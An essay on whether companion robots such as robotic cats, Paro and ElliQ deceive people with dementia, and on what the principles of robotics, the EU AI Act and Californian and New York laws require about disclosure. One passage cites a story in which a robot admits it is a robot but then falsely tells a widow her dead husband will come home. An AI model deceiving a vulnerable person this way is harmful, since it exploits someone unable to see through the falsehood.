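In 2010, two British research councils brought together a group from technology, the arts, law and social science, which drafted five principles for people who design, build and use robots. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) gives two versions of the fourth principle. In the semi-legal version, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and "their machine nature should be transparent". In the version for the general public, "the illusion of emotions and intent should not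 be used to exploit vulnerable users".

It is unclear what counts as exploiting someone. On a narrow reading, a maker exploits users by taking unfair advantage of them for its own gain. The drafters' commentary supports this reading with the example of a company that waits until someone is attached to a robot toy and then claims that the toy has needs that cost the family money. Joan's cat isn't exploitative in this sense, since it needs only batteries. On a broader reading, a design exploits vulnerable users whenever it works because they can't see through it, even if nobody cheats them. Joan's cat is exploitative in this sense, at least at teatime, when she can't see through it.

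The semi-legal version fits the broader reading better because it calls for transparency in general. The public version doesn't mention transparency and seems to permit the illusion as long as nobody abuses it. History of Information's *Ethical principles for Designers, Builders and Users of Robots* paraphrases the principle as a ban on exploiting vulnerable users "by evoking an emotional response or dependency", which might rule out Paro altogether. The drafters found this principle the hardest to express. One of them, Sorell, later joined Draper in arguing that Paro involves no deception.

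The drafters thought robot toys could give pleasure and comfort to people who can't keep pets, so they did not want to ban them. They wanted anyone who owns or interacts with a robot to be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is, perhaps with a bar code or a public register. This would not help Joan much, because she is unlikely to consult a register and her son, who could, already knows that the cat is a robot.

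Later policies often did not mention deception. Dosso and colleagues analysed 47 policy documents on social robots, published between 2010 and April 2021. About a third mentioned deception, while 47% mentioned discrimination and 60% recommended respect for human rights and dignity. The researchers then interviewed 17 people in Canada: nine family carers, six professionals and two people who had experience of dementia themselves. All 17 talked about privacy, but only five mentioned deception.

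Only two participants had dementia, so the study can't show how much deception matters to people with dementia. It is more useful for deciding how to make policy. Participants wanted simple, consistent rules that address dementia specifically, affordable robots, and a say for people with dementia from the start. One professional objected to companies making policy because they have to think about profit, which is a fair reason not to rely on a company's own code.

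### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and one of its bans could in principle apply to companion robots. Article 5(1)(b), which took effect in February 2025, prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation if this materially distorts someone's behaviour, intentionally or not, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

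Joan is vulnerable because of her age and disability, and a robot pet changes her behaviour, since she stops trying the front door. But it does her no significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* define such harm as a serious effect on someone's health or finances, although a smaller effect may be enough when the person is vulnerable. One of the Commission's examples is a robot that forces older people to do things against their will and seriously damages their mental health, which is far more harmful than a mistaken belief about a cat.

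The Irish resident who kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot cat could not walk safely alone. If an AI pet had begged her for milk and she had broken a hip fetching it, a lawyer could argue that its maker should have foreseen the injury.

The ban does not affect lawful medical treatment. The European Commission gives the example of AI used in psychological treatment for a mental disease, in line with medical standards and with explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. A clinic could treat someone like Joan with a robot if her representative agreed. Her son's gift is not medical treatment, but it doesn't need the exception if it does no significant harm.

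Article 50(1) of the Act also requires makers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk AI will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that the delay does not extend to systems that interact directly with people.

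Makers need not disclose that a system is AI if this is already obvious, but the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It gives a lifelike AI robot pet as an example of a system that is not obviously AI. Visible mechanical parts help, but a maker can't rely on the exception if the likely users include people with cognitive disabilities who would find the machine harder to recognise. A notice in the manual is not enough by itself. The Commission expects periodic reminders where users are elderly or may become attached to an AI companion. It also wants the system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused.

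The EU AI Act covers a robot only if it counts as an AI system. ElliQ clearly does, and Paro probably does because it adjusts its behaviour to how people treat it, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. The Joy for All cat almost certainly falls outside the Act, because its responses are fixed and the Commission excludes simple automated responses that don't use AI.

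Somewhat oddly, the Act requires disclosure for a talking lamp but not for the robot that people are most likely to mistake for a pet. EU consumer law also forbids companies to mislead buyers, but the buyer of the cat was Joan's son, whom nobody misled.

The duty to disclose in Article 50(1) falls only on makers, so Joan's son and the care workers do not breach it by telling her that Monty has eaten. The duty also covers only the artificial nature of the system. The robot in Rosero's story could tell Maria that it is a robot, as the law requires, and then tell her that her dead husband will be home soon.

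### American laws on companion chatbots

Berlinger and colleagues find little American law comparable to the AI Act. However, California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, and neither is limited to software on a screen. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, applies to AI systems that converse in natural language and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke emotional responses, which suggests that it covers devices like ElliQ. But for adults it requires a notice that the system is not human only where a reasonable person would think it was, so a talking device that looks like a lamp may not need one.

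New York's law, in effect since November 2025, is stricter about reminders. Users must be told, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human when they start an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice is required only once a day. The law applies to AI companions that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. It probably covers ElliQ.

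Neither law seems to cover a robotic cat that only purrs and meows. The notices would not help Joan much anyway, because she doesn't think Monty is human.

### Telling someone who will forget

The European Commission says that disclosure should help people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust a system. Joan can use a disclosure to make decisions about the next few minutes, such as whether to go on holding the cat, but she can't use it an hour later if she has forgotten it. Carli doubts that more information always makes even ordinary users more aware, because awareness depends so much on their psychology.

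Reminders that respond to confusion would affect Joan most. A talking AI cat that followed the Commission's guidelines strictly might correct her every time she called it Monty. The Swedish assistant nurse who thought it "cruel" to keep showing residents the battery slot would surely object. But the Commission asks for disclosure that is proportionate and suits the audience, which may allow a gentler approach. The cat could wear a collar tag labelled "robot cat", which Joan could read or ignore, and answer truthfully if she asked what it was.

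Disclosure is more useful to people who will remember it. If the box and the label are clear, Joan's son knows what he is giving her, and an agency worker on a first shift knows that the cat needs no food. The developer of the on-screen pet also had a sticker on the tablet, but a label that only her son reads may protect the company more than it protects Joan.

A trial could test whether telling residents the truth about a robot makes them less content. Staff would tell half of the residents that a robotic cat is a robot, repeating this when asked, and give the same cat to the others without explanation. Researchers would then record what each resident took the cat to be, how much they enjoyed it and how often they became upset. If both groups were equally content, care homes would have no good reason to leave the robot unexplained.
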